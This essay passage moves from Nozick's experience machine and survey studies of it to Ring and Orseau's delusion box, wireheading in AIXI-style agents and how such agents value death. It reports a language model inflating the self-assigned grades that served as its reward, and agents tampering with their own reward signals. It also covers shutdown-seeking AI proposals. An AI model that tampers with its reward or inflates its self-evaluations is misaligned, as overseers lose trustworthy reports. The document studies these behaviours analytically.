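The timing problem also matters more for some functions than for others. A function that gives one number to a whole world history can assign a lower number because of the burial without specifying when Zed was worse off. A theorist who instead calculates welfare at each moment and adds up the results must assign the loss to one or more moments. The Time-of-Desire View assigns it to moments when Zed was alive and wanted to be cremated, so the value of those moments depends on what happens later. The Time-of-Object View assigns it to the moment of burial, so the sum must include a time when Zed does not exist.

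## What refusing an experience machine shows

Zed's burial falls outside his history because he is dead when it happens. In Robert Nozick's experience machine, a person's experiences don't match reality while the person is still alive. The case can therefore be used to test whether people's goals are only about experience, without raising the question of how anything could be bad for the dead.

### Nozick's machine

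Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asks you to imagine that scientists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel, making a friend or enjoying a good book. Your body would float in a tank the whole time, with electrodes connected to your brain. You would pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. While in the tank, you would not know you were there. Other people could plug in too, so you would not need to stay outside for their sake. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

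In Nozick's second version, from 1989, friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines, and you can program the rest of your life at once. Nozick adds that the question is whether life in the machine would be the best life possible, or tie for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture.

Nozick expects readers to refuse, and gives three reasons. First, we want to act, not merely seem to act. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty, so plugging in is "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines us to a world no deeper than what people can construct.

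He then imagines machines that would repair these defects. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result that you would have produced. He is most disturbed that all of these machines live our lives for us. If we formalized such a goal as a utility function that depended only on results, it would rate using the result machine as highly as producing the results yourself. To capture Nozick's complaint, the function must also depend on who brought the results about, which is also a fact about the world history.

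Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. If only experiences are good or bad for people in themselves, most people who consider the machine will want to enter it.
2. Most people who consider it do not want to enter it.
3. So it is not true that only experiences are good or bad for people in themselves.

The argument threatens every theory that places well-being wholly in the mind, not just hedonism, because the machine can supply whatever experiences a theory counts as best. But the fact that most people want something does not prove that it is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation: so many people care about reality for its own sake because it is good for them in itself. Explaining the refusals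 in another way weakens that inference.

A claim about people's goals requires less support than a claim about what is good for them. If people refuse an experience machine because they want to write a novel rather than seem to write one, their goals are about more than experience, whether or not living in reality is good for them.

### Choosing a life and comparing two lives

People can refuse to enter an experience machine for reasons unrelated to their own welfare. Hawkins says that she would refuse because she would never learn what happened to the people she loves, and that she would want to know even if knowing were bad for her. Her refusal is therefore compatible with the theory that only experience is good for her. Counting only self-interested refusals would require a theory of well-being to identify them, but the argument was supposed to help us find such a theory.

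Roger Crisp proposed comparing two finished lives instead. In Hawkins's version, Molly lives happily in the real world until she is 100. Scientists put her twin, Polly, into a machine just after birth and give her experiences that match Molly's moment for moment. Polly also dies content at 100, never having learned the truth. If only experience matters, the two lives are equally good. In *How to Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2015) defends this kind of comparison and thinks it gives us some reason to reject hedonism, though not a decisive one.

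The comparison removes two distractions: nobody has to leave a familiar life, and nobody has to trust an untested machine, since Polly's has already worked perfectly for a century. Both lives contain equal pleasure, so a reader who thinks Molly's is better must be responding to something other than pleasure.

The formal model's definitions give another reason to prefer the comparison between Molly and Polly. Signing up for the machine is an action, and the person knows at the time that they are doing it, so entering and refusing produce different histories. An agent that cares about nothing outside its history could therefore still refuse, because its utility function could give a low number to any history that includes signing up. Polly never signs up. Her observations match Molly's, and so do her actions if they are defined as the movements she tries to make. Their histories are then the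 same, so no function of the history can rank Molly's life above Polly's.

However, the comparison has the drawback that it tests whose life is better rather than what anyone wants. Hawkins's wish to follow the lives of the people she loves is a distraction in an argument about her welfare, but it is part of what she is trying to achieve. A description of her goals should therefore include this wish, which the choice version reveals.

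### What people choose

Nozick relied on his own sense of what people would say. In 2012 Dan Weijers surveyed four classes of first-year marketing and philosophy students. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) reports that each survey contained one of seven scenarios, including Nozick's original. In a study published in 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested a shorter version of Nozick's scenario, along with scenarios about two pills. The experience pill provides pleasant feelings but leaves the user in the ordinary world, and the functioning pill improves the user's abilities without changing how they perceive reality.

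Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine case in 2010. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a computer program, and to choose whether to stay in it or unplug. He told some nothing about their life outside, others that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

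Weijers also wrote a scenario about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and participants say which would be best for Boris himself, ignoring everyone else. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and presented it to 81 people recruited online.

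| Study | Question | Chose reality or refused the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 79 students | Would you enter Nozick's machine? | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Would you enter the machine? | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Would you take the experience pill? | 47% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Would you take the functioning pill? | 11% |
| De Brigard | Would you leave a machine, knowing nothing about life outside? | 54% |
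| De Brigard | Would you leave it for prison? | 13% |
| De Brigard | Would you leave it for wealth in Monaco? | 50% |
| Weijers, 77 students | Which life is best for Boris, who was happier in the machine? | 45% |
| Rowland, 81 people online | Which life is best for Boris, who would be equally happy in both? | 90% |

De Brigard attributes these choices to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. On this view, people refuse Nozick's machine because they would have to give up their present life, and many would stay in De Brigard's machine for the same reason. He still defends the idea in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) and adds risk aversion as another possible cause.

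The contrast in the table between 84% and 13% is misleading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13% as the share who chose reality when they imagined being connected already, but the figure comes from the prison version, in which three of 24 students chose to leave. Few people would swap an ordinary life for a prison cell, whatever they think about reality. A fairer comparison is the version that gave no information about life outside, in which 54% chose to leave.

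That result is also hard to explain by status quo bias alone. These students were giving up everything familiar for a life they knew nothing about. If they had not cared about reality, most of them should have stayed in the machine out of attachment to the familiar. Some may have been curious or hoped for something better, but most likely both reality and familiarity influenced them. Hawkins points out that De Brigard's machine, unlike Nozick's, provides an ordinary life with good and bad in it. A person can prefer that life to an unknown one without thinking that a machine could provide the best life possible.

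Weijers's Boris avoids some of these problems, because Boris has no single status quo and the participants are not choosing for themselves. The large majority for reality disappears, but the vote of 42 students for the machine and 35 against is close enough to an even split to be chance. In an earlier run, in 2011, about 60% chose the machine for a Boris who had already spent half his life in one, compared with 48% for a Boris who had only been offered a place. Only 16% chose it for themselves in 2012. The wording and the students differed between the two years, but the figures suggest that choosing for a stranger matters more than the stranger's past.

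This might be because people think more clearly about a stranger's interests than their own. It might also be because they know so little about Boris. The story describes how much he enjoyed himself in each place but not what he cares about, so participants have little except pleasure to judge by.

Rowland objects that Boris would be much happier in the machine in Weijers's original story. Someone can think that reality is good for Boris in itself and still recommend the machine because the gain in pleasure is larger. For example, suppose a participant scores a life by its pleasure and adds 5w if Boris lives it in reality, where w is the weight the participant gives reality. If pleasure is 10 in the machine and 4 outside, the participant prefers reality only if 4 + 5w is more than 10, which requires w to exceed 1.2. If pleasure is 7 in both places, the participant prefers reality for any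 w above zero. A participant with w = 0.5 would therefore choose the machine in Weijers's story, by 10 to 6.5, and reality in Rowland's, by 9.5 to 7. The two results are consistent, and only Rowland's story tests whether w is zero.

A weakness of Rowland's own study is that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. Rowland replies that participants also explained their choices, and that only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. Most of them described reality as mattering in itself.

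Weijers and Nicholls (2018) identify a further difficulty, which they call the "freebie problem". If both lives are equally pleasant, choosing reality sacrifices no pleasure, so even a person who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should choose reality in case hedonism is false. The choice then shows only that the person is not completely certain of hedonism. This problem affects choices between lives more than judgments of their value. Someone who is 99% sure of hedonism should choose Molly's life over Polly's but still say that the two lives are probably equal in value. A study that asked for that judgment, and offered "equally good" as an answer, would avoid both problems.

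More people accept artificial pleasure when it leaves their perception of the world intact. In the study, 53% were willing to take the experience pill and 29% were willing to enter the machine. Hindriks told the BBC that the results fit Nozick's intuitions quite well. They do, but swallowing a pill is also more familiar than floating in a tank, which may explain some of the difference. The encyclopedia's objection is that the pill raises the separate question of whether a person's feelings suit their circumstances.

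Later experiments examined more closely what people want to keep. Weijers (2019) tested several versions of the machine to find out whether people valued their relationships, their surroundings or simply avoiding the unknown, and concluded that for many people home is where the people they love are. If so, part of what looks like status quo bias is attachment to particular people, which is not obviously irrational. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Kelly Inglis described a world in which a machine that simulates nothing gives every sentient being constant pure pleasure. Only 5.3% of participants thought this was a good future that we should want to achieve. But the question was about everyone's future, so the answers may have reflected moral views more than views about what is good for a person.

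Most professional philosophers side with Nozick. When a 2020 survey asked philosophers whether they would enter the machine, roughly three quarters leaned towards no (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts* considers whether the survey should have asked what it is rational to do, because a nervous hedonist might expect to refuse and still regard the refusal as a mistake. Training doesn't seem to protect philosophers from error either. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the thought experiment and were only slightly more consistent than other people.

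### Other explanations for refusing

Many people who refuse seem to ignore the terms of the story. By Weijers's count, 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine rejected some part of the description, for instance by worrying that it would malfunction. Another 10% exaggerated how unpleasant the machine would be, and 9% disliked coming out every two years. Löhr found such failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople who chose reality.

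These mistakes reduce the majority but do not remove it. Of Weijers's 79 students, 66 refused and 13 accepted. Discarding every refusal in those three groups would leave about 31, still more than twice the number of acceptances. This calculation favours the hedonist because it keeps all 13 acceptances, even though some of those students may also have misunderstood the story.

Duties to others could also explain why people refuse. Nozick tried to exclude them by letting everyone plug in, but some of the philosophers in Löhr's study still answered that they could not abandon a husband, a son or other dependents. Similarly, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that when we compare a real life with one in the machine, we rank the real one higher because it contributes something to the world, which makes it morally better but not better for the person living it. This objection is fair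 in the case of the twins, since Molly presumably helps people and Polly cannot. It applies less well to the deceived businessman from the debate about unfelt harm, who can do just as much for others whether or not his wife is faithful.

Ben Bramble and Christopher Belshaw doubt that you would survive entering the machine. For the experiences to seem real, the machine must erase your memory of choosing them, and Belshaw thinks it would have to change much more, because an ordinary person who suddenly rivalled Proust would suspect something. If the machine replaces you with somebody else, a hedonist has a good reason to refuse. But this objection doesn't apply to Polly, who enters at birth and has no earlier life to lose. According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), Bramble has a simpler response to comparisons between a machine life and a real one, which is that he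 does not share the intuition that the real life is better. A hedonist who says this is consistent, and the argument can persuade only people who have the intuition.

Matthew Silverstein tries to explain the intuition that we should refuse the machine. He argues that pleasure determines how all our desires form. On his account, we come to want real friends and real achievements because pursuing such things has usually brought pleasure, so the desire that leads us to refuse the machine is itself a product of pleasure. But this account of motivation needs its own evidence, and people who turn down a lifetime of pleasure seem to be evidence against it.

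Even if Silverstein's account is correct, it may not help hedonism. Lin compares it with the idea that we have our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce. That would not show that reproductive success is the only good thing, or that our belief in its value is more reliable than our other beliefs about value. Similarly, the cause of a desire does not determine what the desire is for. A woman may have learned to care about honesty because honest people treated her well, and now want the truth even when it hurts. Silverstein's account could correctly explain how she got her goals, but a utility function that counted only her pleasure would still predict the wrong choice.

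### How the machine differs from a posthumous event

A person who enters the machine still exists afterwards and has experiences there. If life in the machine is bad for Polly, it can be bad for her while she is in the tank, so we can say who is harmed and when. Entering also changes what a person feels, so even someone who accepts the Experience Requirement can think that Nozick's machine is bad for its users. None of this is true of Zed's burial. Lin separates the question of the machine from that of posthumous harm by defining lifetime well-being as the welfare a person accrues during their life, which leaves open whether anything later can benefit or harm them.

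Whether a judgment about the machine carries over to Zed depends on the reason for it. Hawkins distinguishes two reasons for thinking Polly's life worse than Molly's. Polly wants to visit Japan but only seems to go, so the facts are not as she wants them to be. She also lacks knowledge, since most of what she believes about her life is false. A theory could count either reason or both. If someone gets what they wanted but never finds out, this counts as a success on a desire theory but has no value on a theory that values only knowledge.

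The table extends this distinction to Nozick's other reasons and applies each of them to Zed's burial.

| Reason for refusing the machine | Does the same reason make the burial bad for Zed? |
|---|---|
| I want to do things, not seem to do them | No, because the cremation was never going to be something he did |
| I want to be a certain sort of person | No, because the burial does not change what he was like |
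| I want to know the truth about my life | Only if he believed he would be cremated, and false beliefs about the future count |
| I want certain things to be so | Yes, unless the theory ignores desires about times when he no longer exists |
| I want to keep the life I have | No, because he has already lost it |

A person can therefore refuse the machine and, without contradiction, deny that the burial harms Zed. Conversely, Zed could buy the funeral contract and then enter the machine, if he wants nothing from the real world except to be cremated. On an unrestricted desire theory, the machine would then be good for him, but a burial would still be bad. Before using one case to test a theory fitted to the other, a theorist must check that the same reason applies in both.

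Someone considering the machine knows what it is but will forget after entering. Zed, when he considers the contract, knows that he will never learn whether it worked. Both must decide using what they know beforehand, but the machine's user will go on receiving observations, while Zed's will stop. The two cases therefore test an observation-based utility function in different ways. A function that rewards pleasant observations is indifferent between cremation and burial, but it ranks the machine above ordinary life, just as it would favour a delusion box, a device in formal models that lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

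## Goals defined on observations, and the delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau introduced the delusion box to study what an ideal agent would do if it could control its own inputs. They thought it unrealistic to place the agent outside its environment, as AIXI does, because a real-world agent would probably control much of its immediate surroundings, including whatever feeds its sensors.

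### Utility as a function of the history

Ring and Orseau's agents are variations on AIXI, and each has a utility function, a horizon function and a prior. The utility function, u, gives every history h a number between 0 and 1. The horizon function, w, sets how much each future step counts. The prior, ρ, gives each possible environment a probability before the agent has observed anything. An environment here is a computer program that takes in actions and returns observations. AIXI gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so simple environments start out more likely.

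As its history grows, the agent discards every program that would have produced different observations. The total prior probability of the remaining programs is ρ(h). From these totals the agent can work out ρ(o | ha), the probability that it will observe o if it takes action a after history h. At time t it then values its options as follows:

- v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)
- v(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

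The first line defines the value of an action as the average value of the histories it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The second defines the value of a history as its own weighted utility plus the value of the best action available next. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

The agent's beliefs about the world affect its choices through ρ, but u takes only the history as input. The agent can therefore know a great deal about the world but value it only for the observations it produces.

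Some utility functions on histories leave an agent with no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent earns 1 − 1/t for first taking a certain action at step t, and nothing for repeating it. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing. They exclude such cases by requiring continuity, which roughly means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. They show that every continuous utility function has an optimal policy. Orseau had only hinted at so wide a class in earlier work.

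### Four agents

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | Utility of history h | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, a number from 0 to 1 that arrives as part of the observation | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each half as much as the one before |
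| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicted its latest observation, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | Only the step m steps ahead |

The goal-seeker's goal is a pattern of observations, and the agent can reach it only once. A designer who wants the agent to climb a mountain has to describe what it would observe at the summit.

The knowledge-seeker tries to minimize ρ(h). An observation it was certain to receive leaves ρ(h) unchanged, while one it gave a probability of 1/4 cuts ρ(h) to a quarter, because three quarters of the remaining probability belonged to environments it can now discard. Wyeth and Hutter describe such agents as having an "intrinsic desire for surprise". The agent's utility, −ρ(h), is outside the range from 0 to 1 that Ring and Orseau's definition requires, but adding 1 would fix this without changing the agent's choices.

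### How the box works

The delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. Each step has three stages:

1. The agent sends out an action with two parts: a program d for the box, and an ordinary action for the inner environment.
2. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with an observation oᵉ. It has no access to d.
3. The box runs d on oᵉ, and the agent receives the result, o = d(oᵉ).

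At first, d passes every observation through unchanged. The agent does not know that its actions have two parts, so it has to discover the box by exploring.

The reward-seeker can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box earns 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so trying is worth at least P. Not trying earns r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). Trying is therefore certain to be better when

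P > Pr + 1 − P, which simplifies to P > 1/(2 − r).

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box once P exceeds 1/1.5, or two thirds. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent that already expects a high reward has less to gain, so it needs to be more confident that the box exists.

The agent may start using the box before P reaches this threshold, because the derivation compares the lowest possible value of trying with the highest possible value of not trying. If the agent expects r from ordinary behaviour whether or not the box exists, and nothing from a failed attempt to use it, it will try once P exceeds r, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. If the agent still expects r after a failed attempt, any probability above zero is enough.

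*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the reward the agent observes from an inner reward that it never sees. For example, suppose one action produces an inner reward of 0.8 and leaves the sensor alone, while another produces an inner reward of 0 but makes the sensor always read 1. An agent that maximizes observed reward takes the second action.

### Which agents use the box

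The goal-seeker also uses the box, because it can program the box to display observations that meet its goal. If the shortest such sequence has length s and reaching the goal without the box takes l steps, Ring and Orseau's argument implies that the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2^(s − l). Suppose climbing the mountain takes 10 steps, but 3 observations are enough to meet the description of the summit. The threshold is then 2⁻⁷, or less than 1%. If the climb also took 3 steps, the threshold would be 1, and the argument would give the agent no reason to prefer the box.

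The prediction-seeker programs the box to show something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros. Learning that there is a box takes fewer mistakes than learning everything about the world outside it. Ring and Orseau use the result that a predictor makes about −log₂ρ(q) errors before it settles on environment q, where ρ(q) is the prior probability of q, since each mistake removes at least half of the remaining probability. If environments with a box have a total prior probability of 1/8, the agent needs about three errors to learn that it is in one of them. Learning exactly which one could take about 1,000 errors if the true environment has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Once the agent knows about the box, it can avoid the remaining errors by replacing its observations.

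The same difference gives the knowledge-seeker a reason to avoid the box. It already knows what its own program will display, so seeing the display rules out no more environments. With these numbers, ρ(h) would stay near 1/8 while the agent used the box, but could fall towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ if it studied the world outside. Ring and Orseau conclude only that the knowledge-seeker will not use the box consistently, so it might still use it occasionally. Their argument assumes an agent that already knows the true environment, but they expect a learning agent to behave similarly in the long run.

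Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", reserving "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, likewise says that the arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be nearly sure that the box exists. *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on software for simulating AIXI-like agents in a web browser, gives an example of how exploration can fail. The agent starts out believing that the squares next to it are probably traps. It would lose 5 points per step forever in a trap but only 1 per step by waiting, so it never moves and never finds out that there are no traps. An agent with similar fears about unfamiliar actions might never discover a delusion box.

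Once a reward-seeking agent knows about such a device, however, it has a strong reason to use it. Another *AIXIjs* simulation has a square that lets the agent replace every reward with about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the software can handle safely. The ordinary reward dispenser gives 100, so no plan that relies on it can yield as much reward as stepping on the square.

### A language model that grades itself

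Researchers have trained real systems in situations that resemble the reward-seeker's. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) describes training Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to write one-sentence summaries of news articles under three conditions. In the first, the model graded each summary from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In the second, it still graded its summaries, but its reward depended on how closely each one matched a reference summary. In the third, it received this outside reward and did not grade itself.

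When the model set its own reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. With outside grading alone, reward and quality were both about 0.20. The model was also overconfident when its grades had no effect. Its grades then exceeded the measured quality by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they were the reward, so control of the reward explains only part of the inflated grades.

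The poor summaries are weaker evidence than the high grades because the reward in the self-graded condition did not depend on the summary, so training did not favor better ones. A second model, Mistral-7B, still got 75% of simple arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting also prove that if an agent can always obtain the maximum reward by manipulating the measurement, and honest work always earns less, manipulation is the best choice in every state. This matches Ring and Orseau's condition with P = 1, since 1 is greater than 1/(2 − r) whenever r is below 1. But Ring and Orseau's agent chooses the box because it foresees the result, while a language model may inflate its grades because training reinforced high grades.

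Agents can also tamper when it is not the best way to earn reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with extra reward for relieving simulated needs. When the agents had an action that reset those needs directly, they learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75 per attempt, whereas the best successful routes earned at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked. An optimal agent would have reset its needs once or twice and still reached the goal. Ring and Orseau's arguments are about optimal agents, so they do not explain this failure to learn.

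### The box and the experience machine

Ring and Orseau compare the box with drug use but do not mention Nozick. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that a hedonist who maximizes pleasure has the same reason to build a delusion box as to enter an experience machine. An older parallel is Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment, in which rats pressed a bar to send current to their brains' reward centres. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers this an exact analogy for the reward-seeker, because the rat's action also raises its reward directly. The analogy is looser for the other three agents, which have no reward signal.

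Nozick's machine and the reward-seeker's box differ in what the user knows. A person in Nozick's machine believes that the experiences are real. The reward-seeker only needs to change the reward, so it can leave its other observations unchanged and continue to learn about the world. A novelist with a similar box would see that her pages were blank, yet feel as satisfied as if she had finished the book. Wanting to know the truth would give her no reason to refuse the box. In this respect it is more like Hindriks and Douven's experience pill than Nozick's machine. If she refuses anyway, a likely reason is that she wants to write the novel.

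The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace what they observe, so they can't observe the world while they use the box. Ring and Orseau think this makes them more like human drug users.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended. But this agent's goal doesn't include making things in the world go well. If it could either put out a fire or watch it burn, it would choose whichever it expected to teach it more. In one *AIXIjs* simulation, an agent that valued information had only one thing to learn, the location of a reward dispenser. After finding it, the agent wandered at random, because no action had any further value for it. Nozick, by contrast, wrote in 1989 that we want to alter reality as well as explore it. Hibbard, who proposes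 calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world, writes that the knowledge-seeker's utility function is too specialized for most tasks people want agents to do.

The argument that a knowledge-seeker would refuse the box also assumes, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes, that the box cannot generate observations at random. In the *AIXIjs* simulation, agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring to watch a source of random noise placed next to them. A third agent, which valued only what changed its beliefs about the environment, ignored the noise. Nozick's 1989 machine has an optional random device for users who want uncertainty. With enough randomness, it could attract an agent that seeks surprise, even though the machine's experiences would be no more real.

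A utility function defined on the full history could penalize using the box, just as it could penalize signing up for Nozick's machine, because the program d is part of the agent's action. Ring and Orseau's general definition allows this, although the utility functions of their reward-seeker and goal-seeker depend only on observations. But the penalty would not apply if someone else secretly controlled the box, as in Polly's case, even though a person who wants real friends has a reason to object to the deception whoever is responsible for it.

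## How an observation-based agent values its own death

Ring and Orseau's comparison of the four agents assumes the agents are immortal, so none of them risks its life by using the delusion box. Zed will die, and the cremation he wants can only happen after his observations have stopped. A utility function of the history can take account of death, because a history that ends at step 50 differs from one that continues. But somebody has to decide what utility to assign to a history that ends. In AIXI, a technical feature of the agent's beliefs determines that utility, even though nobody specified it explicitly.

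### Missing probability

Some of the programs that AIXI treats as possible environments print a few observations and then stop, or go on computing forever without printing another. AIXI can't exclude them in advance, because no algorithm can identify every program that will eventually fall silent. As a result, the probabilities that it gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure, and the shortfall is the semimeasure loss. For an agent that has history h and takes action a, the loss is

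L(ha) = 1 − Σₒ ρ(o | ha),

where ρ(o | ha) is again the probability that the agent observes o next. Suppose that programs with 50% of the remaining weight predict that a light will come on, programs with 30% predict darkness, and programs with the last 20% print nothing more. The loss is then 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this number as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die at that step. By death they mean that the agent stops receiving observations and taking actions. This fits the formal model, in which a policy chooses each action from a history that ends with an observation, so it can't choose another action until a new observation arrives.

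Under this interpretation, death also has a value. Suppose the light would lead to a future worth 10 and darkness to a future worth 5. The action is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.5, and the missing 20%, the chance of death, adds nothing. The total would be the same if the agent instead had a 20% chance of entering an inescapable state with a reward of 0 at every step. Martin and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds for every policy. An agent that maximizes expected reward therefore behaves as if death were an endless state of zero reward, even if its designers never thought about death.

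This result uses a definition of value that counts the rewards the agent received before it died. An older definition of AIXI's value did not count them. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows the effect with a choice between two actions. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, such as 0.01, and no reward after that, but the environment continues forever. The older definition counts only histories that never end, so it values the first action at 0 and the second at 0.01, and the agent gives up almost all of the available reward to go on existing. Because Zed is certain to die, that definition would value every option Zed has at 0.

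### Rewards below zero

If death is worth 0, whether the agent avoids it depends on whether its other rewards are above or below 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain, immediate death if rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it will choose certain death whenever it can.

For example, suppose an agent can either die now or live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.6 at each. Its designer then subtracts 1 from every reward:

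- Original rewards: living is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6 and dying is worth 0, so the agent lives.
- Shifted rewards: living is worth 10 × (0.6 − 1) = −4 and dying is worth 0, so the agent dies.

This is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which makes the zero point of a utility function arbitrary. Under the theorem, adding the same number to every outcome's utility leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but the designer here subtracted 1 for every step lived. That lowers the value of the longer life by 10 and leaves the value of immediate death unchanged. If the designer had modeled death as ten steps of zero reward and subtracted 1 from each of those too, dying would be worth −10, and the agent would still choose to live.

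Martin and colleagues open their paper with David Hume's remark that age, sickness or misfortune can make life worse than annihilation. A hedonist can agree, because zero on a scale of pleasure and pain means the absence of both. Zero on the agent's scale has no such meaning unless the designer gives it one. The agent in the example has the same prospects before and after the shift, so its choice to die doesn't show that its life is going badly.

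Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the same mechanism for safety, by giving an AI negative rewards so that it will destroy itself once it is able to, before it becomes dangerous. They grant that a suicidal agent would be a hazard too. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes a version whose primary goal is to shut itself down with its off switch and whose secondary goal, if it cannot, is to be helpful to people. Such an AI might still gather power while it could not reach the switch.

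### What the agent believes about its own mortality

AIXI starts out uncertain about its environment, and surviving makes it more confident that it will go on surviving. Suppose it considers two environments equally likely. In the risky one, it has a 10% chance of dying at every step. The safe one is identical except that nothing can kill it. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9. After 10 steps, the odds have fallen from 1 to about 0.35, a probability of 26%, so the agent puts its chance of dying at the next step at 2.6%. After 50 steps, it puts that chance at about 0.05%, although the true chance is still 10% if the environment is the risky one.

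The agent is updating correctly, since an agent is more likely to survive 50 steps in the safe environment. But it can never observe evidence for the risky environment, because the only such evidence would be its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that, as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of death on the path it takes tends to zero, whatever the true risk.

An observation-based agent does not necessarily conclude that it can survive everything. In another example, one action is always safe and another makes the agent jump off a cliff. An agent that never jumps gets the same observations whether or not the fall would kill it, so it stays as suspicious of the cliff as it was at the start.

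AIXI may hardly expect to die in the first place, as Rob Bensinger argues in the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*. A program that reproduces all of AIXI's past observations and then stops at the cliff needs extra instructions for stopping, so a simpler program will reproduce the same observations and continue. People expect to die partly because they have seen others die and consider themselves the same sort of creature. AIXI could watch an identical machine being smashed, but its own observations would continue, and it would have no direct way to apply what it saw to itself.

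Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, trace this kind of failure to AIXI's assumption that it is outside its environment and that no event there can overwrite its policy. AIXI can predict that its observations will stop, but it has no hypothesis in which they stop because something has crushed the computer that runs it.

### Utilities for lives that end

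Wyeth and Hutter's general utility functions assign a number to every history, finite or infinite. If missing probability means death, then the probability that the agent's life is exactly a given finite history is the probability of reaching that history multiplied by the fraction of probability missing at the next step. These probabilities and those of the infinite histories add up to 1, so the agent can calculate an ordinary expected utility over all the lives it might have.

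The value of death no longer defaults to zero, so the designer must now assign a value to each possible death. The function might rank long lives above short ones, or it might give its highest value to lives that end quickly. The agent never observes its own shutdown, but a function of the history can still assign a high value to shutdown, because when a history ends is a fact about that history.

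Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the older sum of rewards with a "perilous" environment. At each step the agent chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ, starting from t = 1.

- Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.
- Always choosing action 2 is worth 2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

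In the second sum, each weight appears twice, once as the discount and once as the chance of surviving that long. The agent chooses the safe option because the double reward does not make up for the risk of losing all later reward.

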